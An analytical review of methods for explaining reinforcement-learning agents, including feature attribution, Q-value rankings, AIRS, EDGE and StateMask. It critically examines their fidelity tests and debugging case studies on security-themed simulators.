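The outcome version uses the expected return of an agent μ that follows the averaged policy in state *s* and its normal policy everywhere else. The prediction version does not change the agent's behaviour and averages the estimated return v̂ over the visited states that share the known features. In both versions, the Shapley formula takes the difference in this value between knowing all the features and knowing none, and divides it among the features.

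The self-driving car that follows road signs shows that a feature can affect behaviour without affecting the outcome. After the first junction, the car reaches a second, where a left turn leads to the destination and a right turn leaves the map. The car loses 1 point for every action and gains 10 for arriving, so the return from the second junction is 9 after a left turn and −1 after a right turn. A car that turns at random when it cannot see the direction on the sign averages 4 there. The direction therefore scores 0.5 for behaviour at both junctions, but its score for the outcome is 0 at the first, where both routes are equally long, and 5 at the second.

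A feature can affect the outcome of an episode without affecting the predicted return. Beechey and colleagues consider a noughts-and-crosses player that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so the expected return is 0 in every state and all the prediction scores are 0. In one position, the opponent is about to complete a line and the agent must block it. The outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two squares, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block. Several earlier papers applied SHAP to a value function, which corresponds to the prediction version, and an analyst who did the same here would conclude that nothing on the board mattered.

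The same feature can also get scores with opposite signs, depending on what is being explained. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent guesses a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It first guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct. This clue gets a large positive score for the next guess and for that guess's outcome, because it narrows the options. It gets a large negative score for prediction, because a clue of 0 would have revealed the whole code and raised the expected return.

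The outcome version measures how much a feature's information contributes to the expected return through the agent's action in this state. This differs from how much the step mattered. In environments A and B, the policy picks L in every state it visits, so the averaged policy also picks L when all the features are hidden. The outcome scores are therefore 0 at both steps in both environments, even though a random choice at the decisive step would lose 5 points.

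With a small change to the example, the outcome score identifies the step that determines the reward, as one might have hoped. Suppose each state shows an arrow pointing to L or R with equal probability, and the agent earns the 10 points by following the arrow at s1 in A, or at s2 in B. For an agent that follows every arrow, the arrow's behaviour score is 0.5 at both steps, but its outcome score is 5 at the step where following it earns the points and 0 at the other.

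This version would suit an operator who wants to know which alerts a network defender's results depend on. It assigns no credit to an action that the defender takes regardless of what it observes, even if that action saves the network.

Exact calculation is feasible only for small problems. The largest example is Minesweeper on a board of 16 squares, with about 175,000 states. Beechey and colleagues outline a sampling approximation but do not test how well it performs. In a large task, the approximation would also need a model of which states the agent visits. For security agents, the framework has so far been more useful for clarifying the question than for producing explanations.

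### Ranking states by differences in value

Other methods drop features altogether and use Q-values to find the states where the choice of action matters most. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score a state by the difference between its best and worst Q-values:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

To summarise how an agent behaves in general, one program runs it many times and keeps short clips around the states with the highest scores. A variant compares each new state with the most similar one already included, to avoid filling the summary with near-identical clips.

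In a test of the summaries, people had to choose the better of two Pac-Man agents, which had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games. Among 40 participants, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with these clips as with random ones, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. This is good evidence that the clips help people compare agents, but the study didn't test whether the highest-scoring state decided the outcome of any particular game.

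Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, want to help people decide when to trust a robot and when to take control. They call a state critical if its best Q-value exceeds the average Q-value over all actions by more than a threshold *t*:

$$\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\bar Q^{\pi}(s)>t$$

The bar marks the average over all actions. If the Q-values are exact and the policy takes the best action, the left-hand side equals the expected return the agent loses by choosing one action uniformly at random.

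Their other definition uses only the policy: a state is critical if the policy's entropy there is low. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. This definition works only if training makes the policy act randomly where little is at stake. Huang and colleagues used an algorithm that does this by adding an entropy bonus to the reward. With a weight of 5 on that bonus, the best policy for environment A would pick L with probability 0.88 at s1 and 0.5 at s2. A policy can therefore contain information about the rewards, but one trained without the bonus may not. Even with the bonus, Huang and colleagues found Q-values more reliable, because a policy can learn to exploit quirks of the environment to increase its entropy.

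The next table shows all these measures for the original policy, which always picks L. The letters *x* and *y* stand for whatever scores an attribution method gives at s1 and s2.

| Measure | A, s1 | A, s2 | B, s1 | B, s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a random choice | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Attribution of the policy's output | *x* | *y* | *x* | *y* |
| Entropy of the policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
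| SVERL, outcome version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best minus worst Q-value | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Best minus average Q-value | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both measures based on Q-values find the decisive step, so methods that predate *AIRS* could already address outcomes. However, Amir and Amir concede that the difference between the best and worst actions' Q-values may make little sense when there are many actions, because an agent would never consider the worst one. A defender with 145 actions probably has a disastrous option at almost every step, which would make almost every step look important. Amir and Amir also warn that a poorly trained agent may fail to recognise important states, because the scores come from its own Q-values. This is a serious drawback for debugging, where the agent is assumed to be faulty.

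*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that in a small Pac-Man game the measure picks out positions right next to the food, where nobody would expect to need guidance. This is a fair complaint about usefulness, but the scores still correctly reflect the consequences, since moving away from the food at that point does lower the expected return.

Ranking steps one at a time can also miss a joint effect. Suppose in a third environment the agent earns 10 points if it picks L at least once. Replacing either L with a random choice does not lower the score, because the other L still earns the points, and both Q-value measures are 0 at both steps. Random choices at both steps would lower the score by 2.5 points on average. The same problem would arise with a network defender that has two chances to block an intruder.

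### Expected and actual returns

Yu and colleagues reject methods based on value functions for two reasons. First, developers may release a policy without its value function. Second, a value function gives the expected return, while the analyst wants to explain the actual return of one episode.

Suppose an attacking agent can try an exploit with a 90% chance of earning 100 points, or take a safe option worth 50. It tries the exploit, which fails, and the episode ends with nothing. The exploit was still the better choice, since its Q-value was 90 and the safe option's was 50, but in this episode the safe option would have earned 50 points more. A developer deciding whether to retrain the agent needs to compare the Q-values, while an investigator reconstructing the failed run needs to know what each option would have earned in that episode and that the attacker was unlucky.

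A value function can supply that information too. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, show that the actual discounted return *G* splits exactly into three parts:

$$G=V^{\pi}(s_0)+\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(A_t+\gamma B_t\big)$$

$$B_t=V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})-\mathbb E\big[V^{\pi}(S_{t+1})\,\big|\,s_t,a_t\big]$$

The first part is the expected return from the starting state. The advantages *A*ₜ measure the effect of the agent's actions, which Pan and Schölkopf call skill. The terms *B*ₜ measure luck, meaning how much better or worse the next state was than the average next state after that action. In the example, if the policy always tries the exploit and there is no discounting, the expected return is 90, the advantage is 0 and the luck term is −90. These add up to the actual return of 0.

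The objection is therefore too broad. The value of one state is an average, but the changes in value along a recorded episode fully account for its actual return. Pan and Schölkopf developed the formula to make training more efficient rather than to explain agents. Estimating the luck terms requires some model of the environment's transitions, and an analyst with only a black-box policy would have neither that model nor the value function.

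The objection is stronger against the gap between two Q-values at a single step, which the ranking methods use. If the policy is random, this gap averages over everything the agent might do later. Suppose the half-trained attacker from the earlier example, which is equally likely to connect to the last machine or waste a move, wastes one move and then connects. With a discount factor of 0.8, its return is 0.8 × 5,100 = 4,080. Connecting at once would have earned 5,100, so the wasted move reduced the return by 1,020. The gap between the Q-values is 1,700, because on average the attacker would have wasted more than one move before connecting. The exact decomposition still gives the actual return: 4,250 − 850 + 0.8 × 850 = 4,080.

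If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, the expected return is the actual return. A Q-value then gives exactly the return the agent would have received after one different action, as it did in environments A and B. The advantages of the agent's own actions are all 0, so the steps can be ranked only by the gaps to other actions. Malware mutation with a DQN should be close to deterministic, assuming that the detector always classifies the same program the same way. Selfish mining is not, because who finds the next block is random.

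Even in a deterministic environment, a learned Q-value is only an estimate. It also differs from the undiscounted return, if that is what the analyst cares about. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 5,100 points that lies 20 steps ahead adds only about 59 to the Q-value, so the ranking may miss an early mistake that loses the network much later. A value function that receives only the defender's observation also has to average over all the places where an intruder might be, even if the simulator contains no randomness. The difference between expected and actual returns is therefore often a problem in network defence.

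### Using both kinds of explanation

An attribution can accurately explain an action without explaining the outcome of the episode. In environments A and B, the scores could describe perfectly why the policy picked L, but they would not tell an analyst which step was decisive. A poor result on a test of fidelity to the outcome, such as RRD, is therefore not evidence that an attribution method explained the policy's action incorrectly.

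Knowing which steps affect the outcome also does not explain why an agent chose its actions at those steps. Two agents in environment A could both pick L at s1, one because of an alert and the other because of a step counter. A random choice at s1 lowers each agent's score by 5 points, so we cannot distinguish the agents by ranking steps. But only the first agent would change its behaviour if an attacker suppressed the alert.

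A developer who wants to know why an episode failed usually needs to know both which step was decisive and why the agent acted as it did there. Yu and colleagues expect analysts to inspect the agent's actions after finding the critical steps. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020) combines summaries of an agent's strategy with saliency maps. For the malware agent, an analyst could first find the edit that most affected the return and then compute an attribution for that edit alone, leaving one set of scores to interpret instead of 500.

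## Step-level explanation and the test against gradient methods

Feature attribution cannot show which steps decided an episode, so AIRS, a method from Yu and colleagues, ranks the steps directly. They tested it against seven other methods, including three gradient methods, and AIRS did best. Their paper is the source of the claim that existing explanations lack fidelity in security. But the gradient methods in this test explained a second network that predicts the return, not an agent's policy. The test is therefore evidence about how well the methods find influential steps, and it leaves open whether attributions explain actions correctly.

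### How AIRS works

AIRS treats the policy as a black box. It trains a surrogate model on recorded episodes to predict each episode's return from its sequence of states, then derives the importance of each step from the surrogate's internals.

Yu and colleagues start from a linear regression that compresses each state to one number and gives each time step a weight. This ignores the order of the states, uses the same weights for every episode and loses information in the compression. AIRS replaces the parts with neural networks. A recurrent network reads the states in order and produces a vector x_i for each step *i*, which summarises that state and the ones before it. Two more networks, θ and *g*, each turn x_i into a single number. The predicted return is

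$$\hat r=\sum_{i=0}^{T}\theta(x_i)\,g(x_i)+b$$

where *b* is a constant. The idea is that θ(x_i) is the weight of step *i* and g(x_i) is the quantity it multiplies. Because θ is a network and not a fixed list, the same time step can have a different weight in each episode. Training adjusts all three networks to reduce the squared error of the prediction, plus a small penalty meant to give similar episodes similar explanations.

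A filter then computes the correlation between the state at each time step and the return, and keeps the continuous half of the steps where the correlation is highest. AIRS ranks these steps by |θ(x_i)|. In driving and malware mutation, it slides a window covering 5% of the episode over them and picks the stretch with the highest average |θ(x_i)|.

AIRS uses the filter because a state common to most episodes cannot explain why their returns differ, but such a state can still be critical. Suppose the car steers around the same barrier at step 40 in every recorded episode. The state at step 40 then has no correlation with the return, although one bad action there would cause a crash. AIRS is also designed to explain episodes individually, but it computes the filter only once, from the training episodes, so it can never select a step from the discarded half, whatever happens in the episode being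 explained.

The results depend heavily on the filter. In selfish mining, Relative Reward Difference (RRD) scores stayed high when the filter kept between a third and two thirds of the steps. Without the filter, scores dropped quickly for every method. When the filter kept almost nothing, scores fell below 1, so correlation alone doesn't find the important step either. In driving, only AIRS depended on the filter in this way.

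The surrogate receives states but no actions. It can detect the effect of an action only through the states that follow, so it may assign the credit for a good action to a later step.

### Whether the weights measure importance

The prediction depends on θ and *g* only through their product. Doubling θ at one step and halving *g* there changes nothing in the prediction, but it can change the ranking. An invented episode of two steps, with *b* = 0, shows how far this goes:

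| θ and *g* at step 1 | θ and *g* at step 2 | Predicted return | Step ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 10 | 2 and 10 | 80 | Step 1 |
| 6 and 10 | 20 and 1 | 80 | Step 2 |
| 1 and 60 | 1 and 20 | 80 | Tie |

All three versions fit the data equally well, so the fit does not determine |θ|. If *g* is zero at a step, that step contributes nothing to the prediction but can still rank first.

Ranking the steps by the product |θ·g| would remove this ambiguity, but another would remain. The vector for step 2 contains information about step 1, so the network could equally well assign 0 to step 1 and all 80 points to step 2.

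The penalty could in principle settle the matter. Write *X* for the sequence of vectors, *f* for the predicted return, and J_g and J_θ for the matrices of derivatives of *g* and θ. The penalty, rewritten with the product rule, is

$$L_\theta=\big\|\nabla_X f(X)-\theta(X)^{\top}J_g(X)\big\|=\big\|g(X)^{\top}J_\theta(X)\big\|$$

The penalty shrinks as θ varies less with its input, and it is zero when θ is constant. It is therefore lowest for the last row of the table, where all steps tie. A constant θ gives every episode the same explanation, so similar episodes get similar explanations. Yu and colleagues set the penalty's weight to one millionth, which probably prevents this outcome in practice but also means that the penalty has little effect on which ranking training produces.

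*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) warned about a related design, in which a network θ weights the inputs before a second network *g* makes the prediction. It cited research showing that such weights may not reflect what *g* has learned. AIRS, which Guo also worked on, multiplies outputs instead of weighting inputs, so the warning does not apply exactly, but the problem is much the same.

The weights may still be useful. Training may favour some solutions over others, and |θ| may follow importance fairly well. The form of the model doesn't guarantee this, so only an experiment can establish it.

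### The fidelity test

Yu and colleagues ran such an experiment in five settings: selfish mining, lateral movement in a chain-shaped and in a random network, malware mutation, and driving. Three of the seven baselines applied plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad to a recurrent network trained to predict the return. Two others added an attention layer or a linear regression to such a network and used its weights. The last two, HIGHLIGHTS and Huang and colleagues' critical states, used the agent's value function. All seven baselines used the same filter as AIRS, and random selection was the reference.

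The measure was RRD, which compares the effect of random actions at the selected steps with their effect at randomly chosen ones. AIRS scored highest in all five settings. The paper gives exact figures only for the random network:

| Method | Source of the ranking | Change in return | RRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRS | Its own return predictor | 1,539 | 1.066 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | The agent's value function | 1,491 | 1.033 |
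| Attention | Return predictor with an attention layer | 1,487 | 1.030 |
| Random selection | None | 1,444 | 1 |
| Critical states | The agent's value function | 1,421 | 0.984 |
| Gradient | Recurrent return predictor | 1,395 | 0.966 |
| Linear regression | Return predictor with a regression layer | 1,395 | 0.966 |
| Integrated Gradients | Recurrent return predictor | 1,393 | 0.965 |
| SmoothGrad | Recurrent return predictor | 1,346 | 0.932 |

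Five of the seven baselines did worse than random selection here, and AIRS did not do much better than random. The steps it selected changed the return by 6.6% more than random steps, and by 3.2% more than those from HIGHLIGHTS. Yu and colleagues admit that the advantage in RRD is marginal, but say the change in return is much higher for AIRS than for the alternatives. The second claim can't be right, because RRD is the change in return divided by 1,444, so the relative advantage is identical.

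The random network is the least favourable setting for AIRS. AIRS had a much larger lead in the chain-shaped network and in driving, and a moderate one in selfish mining and malware mutation. Yu and colleagues suggest that the baselines struggle with long episodes, because attention and regression work poorly on long sequences and gradients fade. But the size of the lead doesn't track episode length well. It was smaller in malware mutation, where episodes have 500 steps, than in the chain-shaped network, where they have 100. Episodes in the random network also have 100 steps.

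Another weakness of the large lead in driving is that HIGHLIGHTS and critical states need Q-values, which a PPO agent does not provide, and the paper doesn't explain where the Q-values came from. The malware result is difficult to check because the code released by Yu, Guo and colleagues does not include HRAT, the malware mutation system. Anyone who wants to repeat that experiment has to ask HRAT's developers for their code.

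AIRS also loses its advantage over random selection when more steps are selected. Every method scored below 1 once the researchers replaced six steps in selfish mining or 30% of the steps in driving, although AIRS still scored highest. In selfish mining, the filter is partly responsible. If the filter keeps half of a 15-step episode, a run of six steps can begin in only two or three places, so the methods' selections can barely differ.

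An exhaustive search would give an upper limit to compare AIRS with. It would try random actions at each step in turn and pick the step that changes the return most, which is close to what RRD measures. Yu and colleagues describe this search but reject it as too slow, and they don't report its RRD. Readers can therefore compare AIRS with random selection but not with the best possible ranking.

### What the gradient methods explained

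The gradient methods in this test calculated how a recurrent network's predicted return depends on the episode's states, and the researchers used the result to rank steps. No method in the test scored the features behind a Q-value or an action's probability.

A poor RRD could then have several causes. The network may predict the return badly, and Yu and colleagues do not report how accurate it is. The gradients may misrepresent what the network uses, possibly because they fade over many steps. Or the gradients may be correct and the network may rely on states that predict the return without affecting it. In the chain-shaped network, for example, the number of machines the attacker controls near the end is enough to predict most of the return. A predictor would therefore rely on those late states, and a faithful attribution would highlight them. If the attacker already controls everything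 it will ever control, a different action at that point does not change the return, so the attribution gets a low RRD even though it describes the predictor correctly.

AIRS can have the same problem. In one successful attack on the random network, it marked the last two steps as most important. Yu and colleagues find this plausible because taking the last machine earns the large bonus. But the last steps are also the most useful for predicting the return, whether or not the attacker could have recovered from a mistake there.

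The experiment therefore supports only the claim that, on these tasks, AIRS ranks steps by their influence on the return better than the seven baselines do, by margins that range from large to very small. The experiment does not measure how faithfully feature attribution explains actions.

### EDGE

EDGE also learns to predict returns from recorded episodes, but its surrogate receives actions as well as states. A recurrent network turns each pair of state and action into a vector, and a small network summarises the whole episode in another vector. These go into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes predictions from how similar a new case is to known ones. It adds up two kinds of similarity:

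$$k=\alpha_t^2k_t+\alpha_e^2k_e$$

Here k_t compares single steps and k_e compares whole episodes, and training sets the two α's. The process produces a number f_t for each step, and a linear regression predicts the return *y*:

$$y=\sum_t w_tf_t+\varepsilon$$

The weights w_t are the explanation, and ε is noise. This design is less ambiguous than AIRS because the Gaussian process gives every f_t the same prior variance, so a step can't easily get a large weight just because its f_t is small.

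The drawback is that w_t is the same for every episode. If step 40 mattered in most recorded games, it will also rank high in a game that was lost at step 12. Yu and colleagues reject EDGE for this reason. Guo and colleagues do offer ways to explain a single episode, such as adding the steps that correlate strongly with the important ones, or replacing the constant weights with the output of a small network, which is close to what AIRS does. But their own fidelity test used the constant weights. Yu and colleagues did not include EDGE among their baselines, so their results don't show whether AIRS improves on its closest predecessor.

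Guo and colleagues tested EDGE on Pong and two contests between simulated robots, a race past a blocker and a penalty shootout. They took the *K* highest-ranked steps, found the longest unbroken run among them, replaced the actions in that run with random ones and recorded the change *d* in the final reward. For a run of *l* steps in an episode of *T*, the score is

$$\log\frac{l}{T}-\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}$$

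where d_max is the largest possible change. Lower is better, and EDGE had the best score in all three games for every *K*. However, the score rewards short runs as much as large effects. In an episode of 100 steps, a run of 10 that changes half the reward scores −1.6, and so does a run of 2 that changes a tenth of it. A method whose top steps are scattered gets short runs automatically. The formula also has no value when the result stays the same, which is common in a game that an agent simply wins or loses.

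The gradient methods in this comparison also explained a recurrent return predictor, so explaining a predictor in place of the agent predates AIRS by two years. These methods did not do especially badly, since the two attention-like methods could not consistently beat them.

Guo and colleagues' second experiment is easier to interpret. They collected 2,000 games that the agent won, found the 30 time steps that ranked highest across them, and made the agent act randomly at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points when EDGE chose the steps and by 30 when the gradient methods did. In the race past a blocker, it fell by 35 points with EDGE and 34 with attention, and in the shootout, by 43 with EDGE and 41 with attention. EDGE was clearly better only in Pong, which is perhaps surprising given how elaborate its model is.

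### What recorded episodes leave out

Environments A and B are as hard for these surrogates as for feature attribution. In both, the policy picks L twice and earns 10 points, but a different L earns the points in each. The recorded episodes are therefore identical, so neither AIRS nor EDGE can learn from them which step was decisive. Yu and colleagues criticise feature attribution for not connecting steps to the outcome, but a surrogate trained on the episodes of a consistent policy may also fail to do this.

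If the agent sometimes explored, episodes in which it picked R would have different returns, and EDGE could learn which choice mattered. AIRS still could not, because both actions lead to the same next state and its surrogate doesn't receive actions. This should be less of a problem in most security tasks, where a successful attack shows up in the next state.

More generally, RRD measures what happens after a random action, while the training episodes mostly show what happens after an action the policy chose. Cheng and colleagues, two of whom helped develop AIRS, concede in their survey that the fidelity of both methods depends heavily on the quality of the recorded episodes, and that both have limited ability to judge "unseen states". They make the same criticism of a third method, the Deep State Identifier, which predicts returns and then masks states to find the important ones.

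*Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) gives an example from the control of a heated fluid. A surrogate of the environment trained on the results of random actions could not predict a flow pattern that trained agents regularly produce, because the pattern was so rare in the data. A surrogate trained on a learning agent's actions could predict it but was less accurate about the starting pattern. The choice of training episodes therefore determines where a surrogate can be trusted. This is a serious concern when explaining rare failures, which are likely to involve states missing from most recordings.

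Recording more episodes will not always help. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) derives a limit on how far before the outcome a step can lie if its influence is to be detectable from outcomes alone:

$$H_{\text{crit}}\approx\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

Here *n* is the number of samples, Δ² is the initial size of the difference, and η, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the difference remains after each later step. With 1,000 samples, Δ² = 9 and η = 0.7, the limit is about 26 steps. In a simulation with ten abstract states, attribution accuracy fell from 89% one step before the outcome to 50%, no better than chance, at around 23 steps. Because *n* appears inside a logarithm, a hundred times as many samples would add only about 13 steps.

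The limit depends on η, which varies between tasks. It appears far too short for a driving episode of 1,000 steps, but an attacker that keeps every machine it takes still holds its early gains at the end of an episode. At η = 0.99, the same formula gives a limit of about 900 steps. The result is therefore a reason to distrust rankings of early steps in tasks where the effects of a mistake fade quickly, but not a general argument against AIRS or EDGE.

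Checking that the surrogate predicts well is not sufficient either. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that simple surrogates of regression networks could closely match a network's outputs and still miss what made the network better than a simpler model. In several cases, the surrogates predicted the data less well than a linear model trained on it directly. These networks were not reinforcement learning agents, but the same problem applies to surrogates of agents. A surrogate might predict most returns correctly from the length of the episode and contain nothing useful about the decision that ended it.

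Inaccurate surrogates can still be useful for ranking. *DreamTest* picks out useful cases for the real simulator, although its simulated episodes drift from the real ones and do not always end at the right time. An analyst could similarly use AIRS to find candidate steps with little computation, then check them by replay.

### StateMask

Another approach is to give up recorded episodes and learn the importance of steps by acting in the environment. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second agent, the mask, alongside the agent under explanation, whose policy stays fixed. In each state the mask either lets the policy act or replaces its action with a different one chosen at random. Its objective is to keep the expected return η of the masked policy π close to that of the original policy π̄:

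$$\min\,\big|\eta(\pi)-\eta(\bar\pi)\big|$$

A bonus encourages the mask to intervene often. The states in which it learns not to intervene are critical. In Pong, for instance, the mask can randomise the movements of the agent's paddle while the ball flies towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle.

This easily separates environments A and B, because masking the decisive L loses 10 points and masking the other loses none. It also detects some joint effects that comparing Q-values at single steps misses. In the environment that gives 10 points for at least one L, the mask can replace either action, but not both, without losing the points. It would therefore keep one arbitrarily, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the other never mattered.

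Without the bonus, a mask that never intervenes achieves the objective perfectly but produces no ranking. The published settings give the bonus zero weight in five of the ten games tested. The ranking may still be informative in those games, because training lowers the probability of masking only where masking reduces reward. But the ranking then depends on when training stops as well as on the objective.

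Because its objective uses expected returns, StateMask also explains what matters on average rather than what decided a particular episode. Yu and colleagues raised this objection against value functions in the same year, and Yu is one of StateMask's lead authors. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that states with positive and negative influence may cancel out. If masking one state gains 60 points and masking another loses 60, the mask can randomise both, and the explanation omits both the mistake and the good move that made up for it.

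The ten games range from balancing a pole to StarCraft II, and none is a security task. The masked agents' expected return differed from the original agents' by 5.2% on average and 15% at most, so the mask mostly achieves its objective. On a version of EDGE's fidelity score, StateMask beat EDGE and two methods based on value functions in every game. Its lead over EDGE was clearest in StarCraft II and the card game DouDizhu, where episodes are long. AIRS was not among the baselines.

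The next table shows how much the agents' win rates fell, in percentage points, when they took random actions at the 10% of steps each method ranked highest. Value-max ranks states by their value, and LazyMDP ranks them by the gap between the best Q-value and the average.

| Game | StateMask | EDGE | LazyMDP | Value-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 84.9 | 63.0 | 36.2 | 0.4 |
| Race past a blocker | 35.9 | 2.6 | 28.9 | 14.8 |
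| Connect 4 | 35.4 | 33.3 | 22.6 | 26.3 |
| DouDizhu | 29.9 | 0.3 | 25.2 | 18.6 |
| StarCraft II | 83.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 77.3 |

StateMask leads in every comparison, but its lead over EDGE in Connect 4 and over all three other methods in StarCraft II is within the variation between runs. The test also favors StateMask, because its mask learned from the effects of random actions and the test applies random actions too. Value-max is a weak baseline, since a state can have a high value precisely because nothing the agent does there can go wrong. The paper attributes value-max to HIGHLIGHTS and to Huang and colleagues, but both compare the Q-values of different actions. All four methods caused nearly the same damage in StarCraft II, and without results for randomly chosen steps, it is unclear how much of that damage came from the ranking.

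The results for EDGE are a further reason for doubt. In its own paper, the steps it selected lowered the win rate in the race past a blocker by 35 points, compared with 2.6 in the StateMask experiments. The settings differ, since Guo and colleagues replaced actions at 30 steps rather than at 10% of them. But even with 30% of steps replaced, the StateMask experiments recorded a drop of only 11.7 points for EDGE. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025), which extends masking to several cooperating agents, ranks the methods differently. In Pong and a highway driving task, random actions at the critical steps lowered the reward by 15% for its own method, 13% for EDGE and 12% for StateMask. In all of these papers, as in the AIRS paper, the new method performs best. An independent comparison of AIRS, EDGE and StateMask on security tasks would be more useful than another test run by a method's own developers.

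Recent work also looks for better alternatives to the random action. *CARL* (2025), a training method for language-model agents that search the web, resamples the action in a state from the agent's own policy and measures the standard deviation of the final reward. More than half of the states had almost no influence on the reward, while about 10% had a standard deviation above 0.4. This measures whether the agent's realistic alternatives matter, rather than whether a senseless action would do harm. The method needs a policy that varies, so a DQN that always takes the action it rates highest would score zero in every state.

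The method in *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) would suit continuous controls better. It trains an adversary that can change a robot's action only slightly, along with a value function for the disturbed task, and uses that function to score how critical each state is. For the driving agent, this would identify the moments when a slight steering error is harmful. Such errors are a more realistic danger than a car that suddenly steers at random.

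## Finding and repairing faults with explanations

A ranking of steps is useful to a developer only if it leads to a better agent. Yu and colleagues present AIRS as a debugging tool, and in their case studies they found two faults in the reward design of Microsoft's network simulator. The faults were real, but AIRS only pointed to a step in one episode, and people worked out the rest.

### What counts as debugging

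Debugging an agent involves locating a fault, identifying its cause and improving the agent. An explanation may help with one of these steps but not the others. Its *debugging value* is the help it gives beyond what the developer could achieve by other means, such as watching replays, reading logs or training the agent for longer.

Feature attribution is most likely to help find faults, since it can show that an agent relies on something it should ignore. To test this, Greydanus and colleagues deliberately made Atari agents overfit by adding an on-screen hint that revealed a good move. Participants watched videos of an overfitted agent and a normal one, which played about equally well. The participants were better at telling which agent had the sounder strategy when the videos included saliency maps.

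The participants did better with the maps than with the videos alone, which counts in favour of attribution. The maps came from the blur method, whose scoring formula Huber and colleagues later found to be faulty, so a map can apparently expose a gross fault without being accurate about each decision. But the task was easier than real debugging, because the experimenters had planted the fault and the participants had a sound agent for comparison. A developer usually has one agent and does not know whether anything is wrong with it.

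Attribution is less useful for identifying the cause of a fault. Suppose an agent defending a network ignores an alert, and the alert correctly scores zero. The simulator may have a bug that keeps the alert's bit at 0, a second alert may carry the same information, or the reward may give the agent no reason to respond. These causes need different repairs, but they all produce the same score.

An attribution also does not show what the agent should have done instead. A developer who finds that an agent relies on a misleading input can remove that input or vary it during training, but has to retrain the agent to find out whether the change works.

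### Retraining a driver and patching a miner

Yu and colleagues first used AIRS to check whether agents behave as intended. In one successful drive, it highlighted the moments when the car passed barriers, which a person would also expect to be dangerous. This makes the explanation plausible, but the explanation did not locate a fault.

Yu and colleagues then tried to improve the driving agent by replaying recorded episodes, collecting the steps that AIRS ranked highest and retraining the agent on them. In 500 test episodes, the success rate rose from 80% to 100% and the average return from 278.94 to 298.90. The average penalty for collisions and traffic violations fell from 0.1 to 0. If the penalty is one point per violation, as the paper describes, at most about a tenth of the original runs included a violation, yet a fifth of the runs failed. Some failures probably had another cause, which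 the paper does not discuss.

The agent clearly improved, but the experiment does not show that the choice of steps caused the improvement. Yu and colleagues did not retrain a second agent on randomly chosen steps, or give another agent the same amount of ordinary training. Either might have produced much of the same gain.

For selfish mining, they patched the policy without retraining it. A patch here is a hard-coded rule that overrides the policy in one particular state. To find useful patches, they ran the experiment described earlier, with a random change of action in each of the five states that AIRS selected most often:

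| Private chain, public chain, fork status | Change in average return |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 2 | +0.187 |
| 3, 3, 2 | −0.443 |
| 4, 3, 2 | +0.271 |
| 4, 3, 0 | −0.240 |
| 3, 2, 2 | −0.064 |
| Both helpful patches together | +0.301 |

AIRS highlighted states where the action matters, but only the trials showed which of those states the policy handled badly. In three of the five, the policy did better than a random alternative, so a developer who trusted the ranking and patched all five would probably have made the miner worse. The benefits of the two helpful patches also overlap, since together they add less than 0.458, the sum of their separate gains. Yu and colleagues report neither the original return nor the variation between runs, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement is.

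A random action is a crude repair. The miner has only four moves, so a developer could try each alternative and keep the best. For a single miner, the developer could also find the policy's wrong moves without using an explanation, by comparing the policy with the known best strategy, as Hou and colleagues did.

### From a trap state to a faulty reward

The most impressive case study concerns lateral movement. AIRS ranked a step in the middle of a failed attack highest, which Yu and colleagues found counter-intuitive. They replayed the episode up to that step, replaced the next action with a random one and let the policy continue. This time the attacker took over the whole network.

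They then looked at what the agent had been doing in the original episode. It kept attacking machines it already controlled and stopped looking for new ones. To find out why an agent would learn this, they examined the reward design and found two faults. The simulator did not subtract the time cost of an action from the total reward, so wasted moves were free. It also paid a reward for attacks between two machines that the attacker already owned. (In the running example of this kind of attacker, repeating an attack earned nothing, so the real simulator was more misleading.)

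Yu and colleagues corrected each fault separately and then both together, trained a new agent each time and measured how often it succeeded in 500 runs:

| Reward design | Chain network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 80.5% |
| Time cost added | 99.3% | 92.1% |
| No reward for attacking owned machines | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| Both corrections | 99.7% | 92.5% |

Either correction alone is enough on the chain network, but on the random network the time cost accounts for practically all of the gain. Yu and colleagues suggest that the other correction hurt performance there by making rewards rarer, but with 500 runs per figure, a two-point difference could easily be chance. Microsoft acknowledged both reports and labelled them as enhancements to the simulator.

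This is good evidence that the reward was faulty and that correcting it helps, but weaker evidence for AIRS. The agent was a DQN, which always takes the same action in the same state, so once an attack leaves the state unchanged, the agent will repeat it. A random action at almost any point in such a loop might have ended it, and Yu and colleagues report no replays from other steps to test this. Counting attacks on machines the agent already owned would also have revealed the behaviour. Someone who understood the simulator then had to trace the behaviour to the reward design.

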